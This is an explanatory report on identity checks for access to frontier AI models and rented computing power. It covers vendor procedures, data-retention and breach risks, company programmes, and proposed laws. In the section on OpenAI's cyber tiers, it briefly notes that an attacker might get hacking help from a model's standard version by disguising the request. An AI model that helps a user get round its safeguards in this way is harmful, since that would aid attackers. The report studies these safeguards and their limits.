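# Identity verification for access to frontier AI models, and the risk of a single point of failure

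## What an identity check on AI access is, and how it can become a single point of failure

An identity check on AI access ties an account to a real person or company before the account holder may use certain models or features. The person usually photographs a passport or driving licence and then takes a live selfie. Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop the Claude and GPT models, ask some customers to do this, and policy researchers want cloud companies to run similar checks on anyone who rents very large amounts of computing power. The checks are meant to keep dangerous users out and to find any who get in. They also create an identity store, a collection of documents, face scans and account records that thieves, dishonest employees and governments may want.

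The procedure comes from banking, where it is called know-your-customer, or KYC. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists what US law requires of financial institutions. A bank must identify its customers, assess the risk each one poses, look more closely at the risky ones, and find out who really owns or controls a company that opens an account. It must also keep monitoring customers and report suspicious activity to the government. Checking a passport is only the first step, and an AI company can adopt it without the rest.

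### Two places for a gate

Egan and Heim define frontier models as "highly capable foundation models that could exhibit dangerous capabilities". A foundation model is a general-purpose system of the kind behind ChatGPT. Their concerns include automated cyberattacks and models helping non-experts design biological weapons.

An identity check can apply to the account that uses such a model, whether a person logs in to a chatbot or a company's software sends requests over the internet. It can also apply to the cloud account that rents the specialised chips on which developers train and run models. BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety courses, describes a division in which cloud companies would check developers and AI companies would check users.

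Egan and Heim give practical reasons for having cloud companies check identity. Few developers can afford their own data centres. A cloud company bills by the chip-hour, so it already knows roughly how much computation each customer has bought. It can also cut a customer off at any moment, which nobody can do with a chip already shipped abroad. Above a set amount of computation, the cloud company would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors, the home addresses and identity numbers of key staff and owners, and a broad statement of what the computing is for. Only a handful of models would have reached the threshold they suggested in 2023, which was about the amount of computation used to train GPT-4. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further, proposing that cloud companies log all access under the user's verified identity.

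A customer can stay under any such threshold by splitting a project among several cloud companies or countries, a weakness that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also acknowledges. Bank customers similarly split up their cash transactions once US banks had to report those above $10,000.

The account gate has a different problem, the volume of requests. Checks on training deal with a few large customers and long jobs, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) observes that checks on everyday use must handle huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software. Neither gate reaches someone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its trained parameters) and runs it on their own machine.

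### One check, step by step

Persona, an identity vendor in San Francisco, carries out Anthropic's identity check on Claude users. The check is a convenient example because both companies have described what they do.

The user begins by photographing a physical identity document. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* rules out scans, screenshots and digital driving licences. The picture goes to Persona, not to Anthropic's systems. According to its *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026), Persona may also collect the user's IP address, device details and rough location, and may get information about the phone account from the mobile carrier. To check that the details are real, Persona may query government identity registries, credit bureaus, utility companies and postal databases. The queries name the person, but Persona states that it never tells these sources the purpose.

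The user next takes a live selfie, because someone other than the owner could present a genuine passport. Persona's software extracts the facial geometry (a set of measurements of the face) from both the document photo and the selfie, and compares them. The vendor now has these measurements, which are more sensitive than a copy of a document because a person can replace a stolen passport but not their face.

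Many KYC routines then add watchlist screening. Persona's *Watchlist Report* describes a check that compares a person's name, along with their birth date and country if the client supplies them, with more than 200 sanctions and warning lists. Clients can have the check repeated for as long as the person remains a customer. It is unclear how far AI companies screen individuals this way. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* includes "compliance or risk screening" for businesses, while Anthropic's description of its check covers the document and the selfie but mentions no watchlists.

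Persona then sends the AI company a result, such as "verified" or "not verified", with supporting signals, and the AI company decides whether to grant access. Persona's *Your identity matters. So does your privacy* explains that the client can normally see what the user submitted as well as the result, and that Persona's staff review a case by hand only if the client has set the process up that way. OpenAI tells applicants that it will not give further details of a particular decision and that nobody can manually override a result.

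After the check, Persona holds the document image and the selfie. Anthropic keeps no copies, but it can open the records through Persona's platform, such as to review an appeal, and it decides how long they are kept. Depending on the client's instructions, Persona destroys the face scans when the check is finished or within three years of the person's last contact with Persona, unless the law requires it to keep them longer. It may store biometric data with Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and MongoDB. Both Anthropic and Persona will hand over data in response to valid legal demands. A user who has shown a passport to one company has therefore, in practice, left data with several, under retention rules that the user did not choose and may find hard to discover.

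### Four things the check might be for

The word "verification" covers four different jobs, and a good deal of disagreement about identity checks comes from running them together.

Identification establishes who someone is. The US standard, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), calls this process identity proofing and divides it into resolution (picking out one unique person), validation (confirming that the documents and details are genuine) and verification (confirming that the applicant is their rightful owner). It defines three levels of confidence in the result. The highest requires an on-site session with a trained agent, so a check completed at home on a phone cannot reach it. Such a check can reach the middle level, which is meant to withstand basic forgery and stolen documents, but only the highest level is meant to withstand advanced forgery.

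Authentication, such as a password or passkey, establishes that the same person has come back, even if the company has never known that person's name. An identity check doesn't establish who uses the account later. If a user passes the check on Monday and sells the account on Tuesday, the company's record still names the seller.

Authorisation determines what an account holder may do. OpenAI tells verified customers who still cannot use a feature that verification is only "one part of access eligibility". A company may know exactly who someone is and still refuse them. It may also need to know only one fact about them, such as their membership of an approved laboratory, without needing their name. Anonymous credentials rely on this distinction. They are signed digital statements that prove a fact about the holder without revealing who the holder is.

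Attribution establishes who was behind a particular use of a model. Temoshok and colleagues give accountability for high-risk actions, such as changing the rate at which a dam releases water, as one reason to identify people online. Besides a name, an investigator needs a log of what the account did and some reason to believe that its owner was the one using it. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs that may include prompts and responses. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* (2026), the company keeps everything sent to and produced by some of its most capable models for 30 days, for safety purposes. With a log but no name, a company can still spot a pattern of abuse and close the account, but it cannot tell the police who was responsible.

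### Three ways to fail

A single point of failure is one component whose breach, error or capture harms everyone who depends on it. Security engineers commonly divide the protection of data into confidentiality, integrity and availability, and NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, the rules of the US standards agency for identity services, use the same terms. Each gives the phrase a different sense here:

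- Secrecy: a thief breaks into one vendor's storage and takes the passports and faces of everyone it has checked.
- Integrity: a criminal buys one verified account, and the AI company treats every request from it as the work of a known customer.
- Availability: the vendor's system breaks down, or a government issues one order, and nobody can get through the gate.

Measures that reduce one risk can increase another. A second copy of the records protects against an outage but gives thieves a second target. Deleting the records early protects secrecy but removes the means of tracing a customer whose misuse comes to light months later. Stricter checks make forgery harder, but usually require collecting more information about everyone. Some measures have smaller drawbacks. For example, OpenAI lets each individual verify only one account or organisation, which limits what someone can open with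 a single borrowed identity. Staff may also leak records they can read or take bribes to approve applicants, so NIST requires controls against collusion wherever staff take part in decisions.

Availability gets the least attention of the three, but a related case has already occurred. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign users from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within days of their release, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026). The order applied to Anthropic, not to an identity vendor, but a company can't block only foreign users unless it can tell who is foreign. Techzine suggested that Anthropic might use its new power to ask consumers for identity documents to bring the models back. Anthropic spokesperson Thariq Shihipar denied a connection, calling the identity policy "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos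 rollout", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (2026).

### A passport joined to a diary

Banks, airlines and mobile operators also hold identity documents, but AI companies are unusual because the account they link to a passport may also contain long private conversations. BlueDot Impact describes this as a drawback of identity checks, since people use chatbots as therapists and close friends, and verifying their names ties what they confide to an identifiable person.

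Anthropic's consumer privacy policy of July 2026, which ConductAtlas reproduces alongside the previous version, covers both what users type and Claude answers, and images of identity documents and facial geometry templates. The policy allows Anthropic to share personal data with authorities when the company believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary, for example to comply with the law or prevent serious harm.

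The ID images and the chats are stored separately, which is a real protection, because someone who stole only Persona's image files would get faces and passports but no chats. But Anthropic can look up a verification record and also holds the conversations, so anyone who can compel or corrupt Anthropic could link the two. Time limits reduce this risk but don't remove it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets a 30-day limit for erasing chats that users delete, but the company may keep a chat that its automated systems flag as a violation for up to two years, and the associated safety scores for up to seven. Shihipar described the people facing identity checks as a "small subset" whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned. If so, the users who must show a passport are likely to be those whose conversations Anthropic keeps longest. Keeping those records makes sense for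 investigating violations, but it is unfortunate for anyone flagged by mistake.

Little of this applies to identity checks by cloud companies. Egan and Heim designed their scheme so that the cloud company would count chip-hours without reading a customer's code or data, and some cloud services make it technically impossible for the company to read them. The company's identity records would contain the personal details of directors and owners, which are worth stealing, but nothing customers had confided.

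### The positions and what divides them

There are three positions on these checks. Supporters say companies should verify the identity of people who use the most capable models, because people whose names are on file are easier to deter, exclude and trace. Opponents want no central store of identity records, because they expect any such store to leak or fall under someone's control eventually, and ordinary users to bear most of the harm. Advocates of anonymous credentials want a separate body to check each person once, so that the AI company sees only a signed proof that the check took place.

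The choice among them depends mostly on four questions of fact. How much does knowing a customer's identity help against misuse, beyond what a company achieves by watching how accounts behave? How often do identity stores fail? Who can compel a company to open one, or to use it against its own customers? Can investigators trace serious abuse without a central store of names? The case for verification depends most on the first question, because a check that stops little misuse cannot justify even a modest risk of a breach. The case against central stores depends on the second and third. The case for anonymous credentials depends on the fourth, because if investigators cannot trace serious abuse without a central store, the credentials protect the people the checks are meant to catch.

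## Who must prove identity today, and who would have to under proposed laws

Most people can still use a leading chatbot without showing an identity document. OpenAI and Anthropic ask for documents when a customer wants certain models or features, when an account looks suspicious, or when the company needs to know a user's age. Some local laws require age checks, but otherwise the two companies set these rules and can change them. Proposed US laws would make some checks compulsory, and one bill, the GUARD Act, would extend them to everyone who uses a chatbot.

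### OpenAI's business customers

OpenAI first asked for ID from organisations that build products on its models. In April 2025 it introduced Verified Organization, which gave them access to advanced models if they provided a government-issued ID from a supported country, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, so someone who kept losing accounts could have reused the same ID about four times a year.

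OpenAI has since replaced the 90-day clause with the flat limit of one account or organisation per person, and warns that it may block access after further attempts. The stricter limit is awkward for people such as freelance developers who set up accounts for several clients.

OpenAI may also check the business. The applicant supplies the company's legal name, address, and tax or registration number, describes what the company does, and may have to show that they are authorised to act for it. OpenAI can compare these details with official registers. Some products require the business check, some the personal check, and some both. Advertisers need only the business check.

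These customers keep their existing access if they fail the identity check, which is required only for stronger features. Some ordinary users face a harsher rule. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, the company occasionally asks for a government ID to confirm that a person may use its services at all, and it makes no exceptions.

### Security researchers

Individuals face the most demanding checks for cybersecurity work. Defenders and attackers both start by finding a flaw in a program, so a model that refuses dangerous requests will also refuse some of the people who defend networks. OpenAI's Daybreak programme, formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber, relaxes those refusals for approved customers.

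OpenAI offers two tiers of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Red is for more advanced security testing and vulnerability research, and it includes access to specialised cyber models. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and OpenAI reserves Red for businesses, with a few exceptions.

Customers can use OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, without approval if their plan includes it, but with the model's standard safeguards. Blue approval alone doesn't change that, because only Red reduces the model's refusals. The identity check therefore affects only how much help the model gives with hacking. An attacker who can get what they need from the standard version, perhaps by disguising the request, doesn't have to pass the check.

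Individuals who apply for Blue verify their identity through Persona. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID check, know-your-customer checks and other signals, such as the state of the applicant's device. OpenAI announced that from 1 September 2026 individual members would need a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential that stays on a small physical key. OpenAI's later troubleshooting guide gives 1 October as the deadline for existing members.

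An applicant needs a paid plan and a registered key before the identity check can begin. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not count. OpenAI inspects signed information from the key to confirm the key's model. A member who switches off the extra account protection loses access and must complete the identity check again.

A thief with a stolen password cannot log in without the key, but a dishonest member can still hand the key to someone else.

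OpenAI may review an organisation as a whole instead of checking each employee's documents, and the organisation's administrators then choose which staff get access. For GPT-6 Cyber, a model that requires its own approval on top of Red, OpenAI accepts requests only from internet addresses on an agreed list. So for its most sensitive cyber tools, OpenAI relies more on an organisation's reputation and internal controls than on identity documents. If an employee misused such a tool, OpenAI would know which organisation to contact but might need its help to identify the employee.

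When deciding whether to approve applicants, OpenAI also weighs their identity, the risk, the intended use and whether they can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A purchase or contract does not guarantee access. OpenAI once found a technical fault in its verification, removed Blue access from the individual accounts affected and told their owners to apply again, with no promise of approval.

Anthropic runs a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. According to a September 2026 email from Anthropic's Safeguards Team, approval applies to an organisation's account and covers "dual-use" work, which could serve defence or attack. Approved organisations still cannot use Claude to develop ransomware, and they can appeal when a safeguard blocks legitimate work.

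### Age checks

OpenAI's age check collects similar documents but keeps them for much less time. ChatGPT predicts whether each user is under 18 from signals such as the topics they discuss, the times of day they use it and the age of the account. If the system mistakes an adult for a teenager, it moves the account to a version with extra protections, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. The user can stay there or prove their age to Persona with a live selfie, a government ID or both.

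Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate, and it stops running age prediction on the account. A user who dislikes having their conversations analysed for signs of youth can therefore stop this by showing a document to an outside firm.

Age verification is compulsory in some places. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* explains that Italian accounts can be deactivated if their owners miss the deadline to verify. Owners can recover their accounts by verifying through Stripe, a payments company, but that check does not lift the teenage protections. An adult who wants them removed must verify again with Persona, and so may give personal data to two vendors to prove their age.

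The seven-day limit shows that Persona can delete the evidence from a check quickly when its client wants that. An age check doesn't need to help trace a criminal months later, so there is little reason to keep the images. It is harder to say whether checks meant to deter misuse need longer retention, and the companies have said little about this.

### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic introduced limited identity checks in April 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. An earlier version of Anthropic's instructions mentioned only identity verification, but it has since added business verification. A person acting for an organisation now gives its legal name, address and registration number, shows their own physical ID and may have to take a selfie.

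Data-protection law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Persona describes itself as mainly a processor. Anthropic is the controller for its checks, so it can set how long Persona keeps the images it holds. Anthropic does not state this period in its instructions to users.

Anthropic's privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 formalised the practice in a new section on "Verification Data". As ConductAtlas reproduces it, the section covers document images, face measurements, the ID number, the date of birth, any video of the user and the result of the check. The policy applies to the Free, Pro and Max plans. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, Team and Enterprise customers and users of the developer platform come under other agreements. They can still face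 business verification, but the consumer policy does not govern their data.

Anthropic has given more than one account of who must verify their identity. Its policy refers only to "certain circumstances". SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reported that in June the company spoke of a small subset of flagged accounts, and spokesperson Michael Aciman presented the check as a way for their owners to appeal. The company's instructions are broader and include access to particular capabilities, routine integrity checks and "other safety and compliance measures". In November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reported that unauthorised resale of Claude access or use from an unsupported country could also trigger a check.

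These reports may all be true, since a company can flag an account for many reasons. But Anthropic had published no totals for checks or closures by 12 November, so outsiders cannot tell whether the subset is still small.

### When a passport reveals nationality

A passport check also gives the company the user's nationality, which it may not have set out to learn. In October 2026, people who had verified with Russian documents began reporting that they had lost their accounts, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026). One was a paying subscriber living in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude, and others were in Georgia and Armenia. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independent evidence that nationality was the cause, and Anthropic's published rules do not list Russian citizenship as a ground for suspension.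 One user in Georgia shared an unauthenticated message attributing the closure to signs that the account had broken the usage policy.

Reports from holders of Chinese passports were mixed. One told EconoTimes that Anthropic revoked their access after a review had accepted the passport. Another passed a check on 31 October but lost the account after a second check on 12 November, while others kept using Claude. A mixture of causes, such as past logins from China or shared accounts, would fit these reports better than an automatic ban on Chinese passports, which would have blocked everyone. However, user complaints are weak evidence, and people rarely post online about successful checks.

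Anthropic formally restricts access to Claude by location and ownership. People and businesses in unsupported areas, including China, may not use it, nor may companies elsewhere that are controlled from those areas. Russian media reported in November that a new ban on employees of Russian companies was about to begin, but Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) traced the rule to the previous year. The timing probably contributed to the confusion, since Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) had set 12 November as the date for a revised usage policy.

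A passport is a poor test of either condition. It shows citizenship, which the rules do not mention, but does not reliably show where a person lives or who owns their employer. Anthropic does not list owners among the information businesses must supply. To enforce the ownership rule, Anthropic would have to look up the owners in a corporate register or ask further questions, as a bank does.

### Why a digital licence will not do

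OpenAI, like Anthropic, requires a physical document. For its organisation check, it accepts passports, driving licences, national identity cards, residence permits and employment authorisation cards, but not mobile driving licences or digital ID cards.

Neither company gives a reason in its instructions, but the reason may be practical. A vendor that compares photographs of documents can handle passports from most of the world, whereas digital licences use several different systems and many countries don't issue them. Supporting only physical documents is simpler and excludes fewer people.

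By refusing digital documents, providers prevent users from choosing to reveal less. A mobile driving licence built to the international standard can confirm that its holder is over 18 without giving a name or address, while a photograph of a plastic licence shows everything printed on it. OpenAI's age check lets users cover their ID number, but the name, date of birth and portrait must stay visible.

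### Renting computing power

The US government has tried since 2021 to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers. On 19 January that year, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, directing the Commerce Department to write the rules. The order was meant to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers to hide their attacks, and the government later extended the effort to advanced AI.

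The department published its proposal in January 2024. Each US cloud company would need a customer identification programme and would have to make sure that foreign resellers of its services had one too. The company would first ask every customer for enough information to tell whether they, or the account's ultimate owners, were foreign. It would verify the identity of foreign customers and collect their name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. It would keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

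The proposal set no minimum rental size, so even a foreign student renting one small server would have had to identify themselves. Egan and Heim's scheme would apply only to customers renting very large amounts of computing power. Under the proposal, companies with strong programmes against abuse could apply for an exemption, and the department could restrict or forbid accounts for particular foreign customers or countries.

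A separate part of the proposal drew on President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 and would have made cloud companies report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model capable of assisting cyberattacks. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the reporting requirement. Trump's own 2021 order remained in effect, so the department could still require identification, but it had issued no final rule by the end of 2025, so the proposal was not yet binding.

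California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to record the identity, payment details and purpose of any customer renting enough computing power to train one of the largest models. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It does not require cloud operators to identify their customers, and it places no obligations on people who use the models.

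Congress has also considered using export controls to regulate rented chips. US law restricts the shipment of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company may be able to rent the same chips in a data centre elsewhere. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department require licences for this kind of remote use. The bill does not itself require identity checks, but a licensing rule would lead to them in practice, because a cloud company can't apply for the right licence, or refuse a customer who needs one, without knowing who the customer is and where they are.

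### Laws that reach chatbot users

China already has a general identity rule. Its provisions on "deep synthesis" (software that generates text, images, audio or video) took effect in January 2023 and require providers to authenticate users' real identities. Providers may not let unverified users publish content through the service. A mobile number is enough, because Chinese carriers register numbers under their owners' legal names. A chatbot company can therefore comply without collecting identity documents, but this gives users little anonymity because the state can trace the number to a person through the carrier.

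The broadest proposal in the United States is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025 after parents testified that chatbots had encouraged their children to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee has since approved it 22 to 0. As introduced, the bill would bar minors from AI companions, which are chatbots designed to simulate friendship or emotional relationships. To enforce that, it would require everyone who uses an AI chatbot to have an account and prove their age.

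The introduced text would require companies to check age using a government ID or another commercially reasonable method that reliably separates adults from minors. A typed date of birth would not be enough. Companies would have to freeze existing accounts until the owners had verified their age, and repeat the check periodically. They could hire an outside vendor but would remain responsible for the result. They would also have to collect only the data they need, keep it no longer than reasonably necessary and not sell it, though the text sets no limit in days on how long they could keep it.

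The GUARD Act is about age, so a company could comply without learning anyone's name if a suitable method existed. A face-based age estimate or a digital credential might qualify. But estimates are least certain for people around 18, and fines of up to $100,000 would give companies good reason to ask for documents in doubtful cases. The bill could therefore create much larger stores of identity data than the AI companies' own checks have, although its purpose is unrelated to cyberattacks or biological weapons. A company that had built such a system to check age could later use it for other purposes at little extra cost.

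The table compares the main rules. "Not stated" means that the company's instructions for the check do not give the detail.

| Rule | Who is checked | What is collected | Who holds it | How long | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organisation verification | Customers seeking certain models, features or programmes | Physical ID and selfie if asked; business records | Not stated | Not stated | Company policy |
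| OpenAI Daybreak Blue, individuals | Security researchers who want fewer refusals | Government ID, KYC checks, device signals; hardware key required | Persona runs the check | Not stated | Company policy |
| OpenAI age check | Adults whom the system takes for minors; all users in some places | Selfie, ID or both | Persona; OpenAI gets a birth date or age estimate | Images deleted within 7 days | Company policy; law in some places |
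| Anthropic identity and business verification | Some users and organisations | Physical ID and selfie if asked; business details | Persona holds the images; Anthropic can view the records | Anthropic decides; period not stated | Company policy |
| China's deep synthesis provisions | Users of generative services | Phone number, ID number or business code | Provider, with the carrier able to link a number to a name | No period in the identity clause | In force since January 2023 |
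| US cloud customer rule | Foreign customers, after a first check on everyone | Name, address, payment, contact details, internet addresses | Cloud company or reseller | 2 years after closure or last use | Proposed in January 2024; not final by the end of 2025 |
| GUARD Act, as introduced | Everyone who uses an AI chatbot | Government ID or another reliable proof of age | Chatbot company or its vendor | No longer than reasonably necessary | Bill; approved 22–0 in committee |

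## The case for verified identity

Some supporters of identity checks want governments to know who is training the most capable models, while others want AI companies to know who is using those models. Egan and Heim made the fullest early case for checking those who train models in their 2023 proposal for cloud companies, though Microsoft had already called for something similar. The case for checking users is newer and comes mainly from AI companies explaining their own programmes.

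### Egan and Heim's scheme for computing power

Egan and Heim began with a gap in US export controls that let Chinese companies rent the advanced chips they could not buy. One bill in Congress would have banned such rentals. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because they expected Chinese customers to find other suppliers or build their own, at the expense of US cloud companies.

Access to rented chips is easy to cut off, and renting also allows finer control than selling. A single exported chip is no threat, but a buyer can combine many of them into a powerful cluster without the US government's knowledge. A cloud company can rent a customer a few chips but refuse to rent the same customer thousands. The proposed scheme would not lift the limits on chip sales. It would close the gap those limits leave for rentals, and would also show the government which US companies were building frontier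 models.

The duties would begin at a threshold of total computation, measured in single steps of arithmetic called floating-point operations, or FLOP. The cloud company can estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran and the operations each performs per second. Egan and Heim suggested alerts at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim put the cost of training GPT-4, their reference point, at about $50 million, so any customer near the threshold could afford the paperwork. The government would lower the threshold if developers learned to train equally capable models with less computation, and might raise it if society got better at handling the risks.

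The checks on owners are meant to expose shell companies, which exist mainly to hide who is behind them. Egan and Heim borrowed the US financial definition of a beneficial owner, which is anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or holds at least 25% of it. The cloud company would compare the customer's answers with official registers and, where relevant, ask who else would use the rented chips.

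Cloud companies would then report customers who fit a "high-risk" profile set by the government. The profile might include companies on US sanctions or export blacklists, companies with unexplained funding, and companies whose directors have close ties to a country of concern. It might also include any customer who requests far more computing power than today's leading models need. This could flag a customer whose documents are all in order, because it concerns what the customer may be about to build. The cloud companies would keep records of the large requests they approved and refused, for use in later investigations.

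A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme, and regulators could order a cloud company to stop serving a customer. Egan and Heim wanted substantial penalties because of what had happened in banking. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reporting, though customers also became more evasive.

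Later proposals keep the identity check and add other controls. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) discusses it alongside classifying what customers run and tracking how much computing power they use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would require cloud companies to refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone unverified, with penalties up to criminal prosecution. This proposal has a more ambitious purpose, since governments could use the same controls to pause frontier training altogether.

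Egan and Heim acknowledge that their scheme has limits, because a cloud company can check who a customer is more easily than what the customer is doing. Training a model and running one both take a lot of computing power, and the company cannot always tell them apart without looking at private data. Egan and Heim suggest using clues such as how the chips are networked, which the company already knows from the order. This would protect customers' privacy but leave some doubt about what the chips are used for.

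Cloud companies would have to share information to catch a customer who splits a project among several of them, and US competition law might restrict that. One technical remedy is private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. Egan and Heim still expected malicious customers to keep hiding their identities. They also accepted that the scheme would miss some dangerous models, because models that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons can be far too small to reach the threshold.

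### Deterrence, bans and evidence

Anthropic introduces its identity checks with the sentence "Being responsible with powerful technology starts with knowing who is using it." Knowing a user's name could reduce misuse in several ways, and each depends on different conditions.

Identity checks can prevent harm through deterrence, because a person who has shown a company their passport and face has reason to think the police could find them, and may decide not to misuse the model. This should work best on people with something to lose, such as a bored student or a resentful employee, and worst on a foreign intelligence officer whose own government ordered the attack. Supporters can accept that limit because a frontier model adds most to the abilities of people who lack skills, while a state can hire experts. Deterrence also requires users to believe that somebody will notice what they do, so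 an identity check without monitoring would deter few people for long.

Verified identity also makes bans harder to evade. Closing an abusive account identified only by an email address achieves little, since the owner can create another address in minutes. Phone numbers are only slightly better. Anthropic, for example, lets one number verify up to three accounts. If every new account required an identity document, a banned person would need to borrow, buy or forge one each time they came back, while an honest user would need to be checked only once.

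This argument supports wider checks than Anthropic currently makes. If a company asks for documents only after it has flagged an account, a banned user can open a new account and use it until the company flags that one too. To make a ban last, the company or its vendor must also keep something that identifies the person, such as a document number or a face template. Deleting everything right after the check would protect the user's data but let a banned user return with the same passport.

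The third use of verified identity is as evidence. According to TechCrunch (2026), Anthropic's stated reasons for requiring ID include investigating fraud, abuse and criminal conduct. An investigator who finds an attack in a company's logs can start from a verified name instead of tracing an email address through several other companies. Even if that person's account was stolen, the police have a witness to question. Records can also help an innocent user, for example by showing that a stranger logged in from a new device.

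OpenAI and Anthropic both link identity verification to data retention. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that the company's more permissive models may come with limits on zero-data-retention arrangements. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires data retention by default, with exceptions for some organisations. The evidence argument therefore involves retaining users' data as well as their names.

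### Tiered access

The argument for tiered access differs from the others because verified users get something in return. Companies withhold some abilities by default but allow them for people who can show a legitimate need. Supporters argue that without identity checks, companies would have to either deny those abilities to defenders and medical researchers or let criminals use them too.

In security work, defenders and attackers may ask for the same thing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine. Scientists who make a live vaccine must grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

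Anthropic's experience with Claude Fable 5 suggests that a company can unblock many requests, but not all, without knowing who is asking. It launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that inspect requests and answers, sent those requests to a less capable model. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifiers and cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests, so people could again ask about symptoms or laboratory results without verifying their identity. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design stayed blocked because they could serve either a drug developer or a weapon maker. More precise classifiers can tell homework from weapons research, but they cannot reliably distinguish between two experts who ask the same question for different reasons.

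Knowing who is asking might help. Anthropic has opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, which relaxes the biology safeguards for approved professionals. It also offers its most capable model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2 but is reserved for vetted defenders and life scientists. OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.5-Cyber. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says the company trained the first version mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

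A passport alone does not show that someone is a defender, and Anthropic requires much more for its higher levels of cyber access. It has offered three levels since October 2026. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two days. Red Team Access, for organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test security, allows up to 75 users and requires background checks. A small testing firm with no recognised accreditation must show that it has existed for at least a year and employs at least two testers with relevant certificates. Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids, allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

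Identity matters in these programmes because the other evidence has to belong to the applicant. Anthropic asks that the name on a certificate match the person or organisation it is verifying. Without this check, an attacker could submit a real security researcher's qualifications.

OpenAI also argues that identity checks are fairer than having a company "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that risk depends on the user as well as the model. Clear criteria, including identity verification, would let it approve a lone volunteer as readily as a large bank. This is a good argument against admitting only a company's favoured partners, but it applies better to the lower tiers of access than to the upper ones. Deciding whether a group of professional hackers should get a less restricted model still takes discretion, and Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole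 discretion if it sees violations of its policies.

Companies can also share some of a model's benefits without giving users direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos in the background and return only a specific result, such as a suggested fix for a flaw. Anthropic considers the risk much lower because the user cannot tell the model to write an attack. Such products reduce the number of people who need special access, but they do little for researchers whose work is too varied to fit a fixed product.

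### Who answers for an agent

When a chatbot only answers questions, a person must still act on the answer, and the law can hold that person responsible. An AI agent can carry out the action itself, for instance by running code on someone else's computer, but a court cannot fine or imprison software. Supporters of verified identity conclude that a person or company must be responsible for what an agent does, and that anyone the agent harms must be able to find out who is responsible.

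*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) applies this reasoning to the most capable systems, including those that can act as autonomous agents. It proposes that providers host these systems, check users' identities, log their activity and be able to revoke their access, so that every use is "traceable to an accountable party". OpenAI also says that wider cyber access depends on knowing which systems a user is targeting and whether the work is authorised. For example, an agent probing a bank's network may be doing what the bank hired its operator to do, but the provider can judge that only if it knows who the operator is and whether the bank agreed.

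OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* shows how a contract can impose such responsibility. An approved organisation must name someone to oversee access and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. It must also cover third-party claims against OpenAI that arise when the organisation's login details are used in breach of the terms. OpenAI could not enforce these promises against an anonymous account holder, and they would offer little protection if made by most private individuals, who could not pay for serious damage even if identified.

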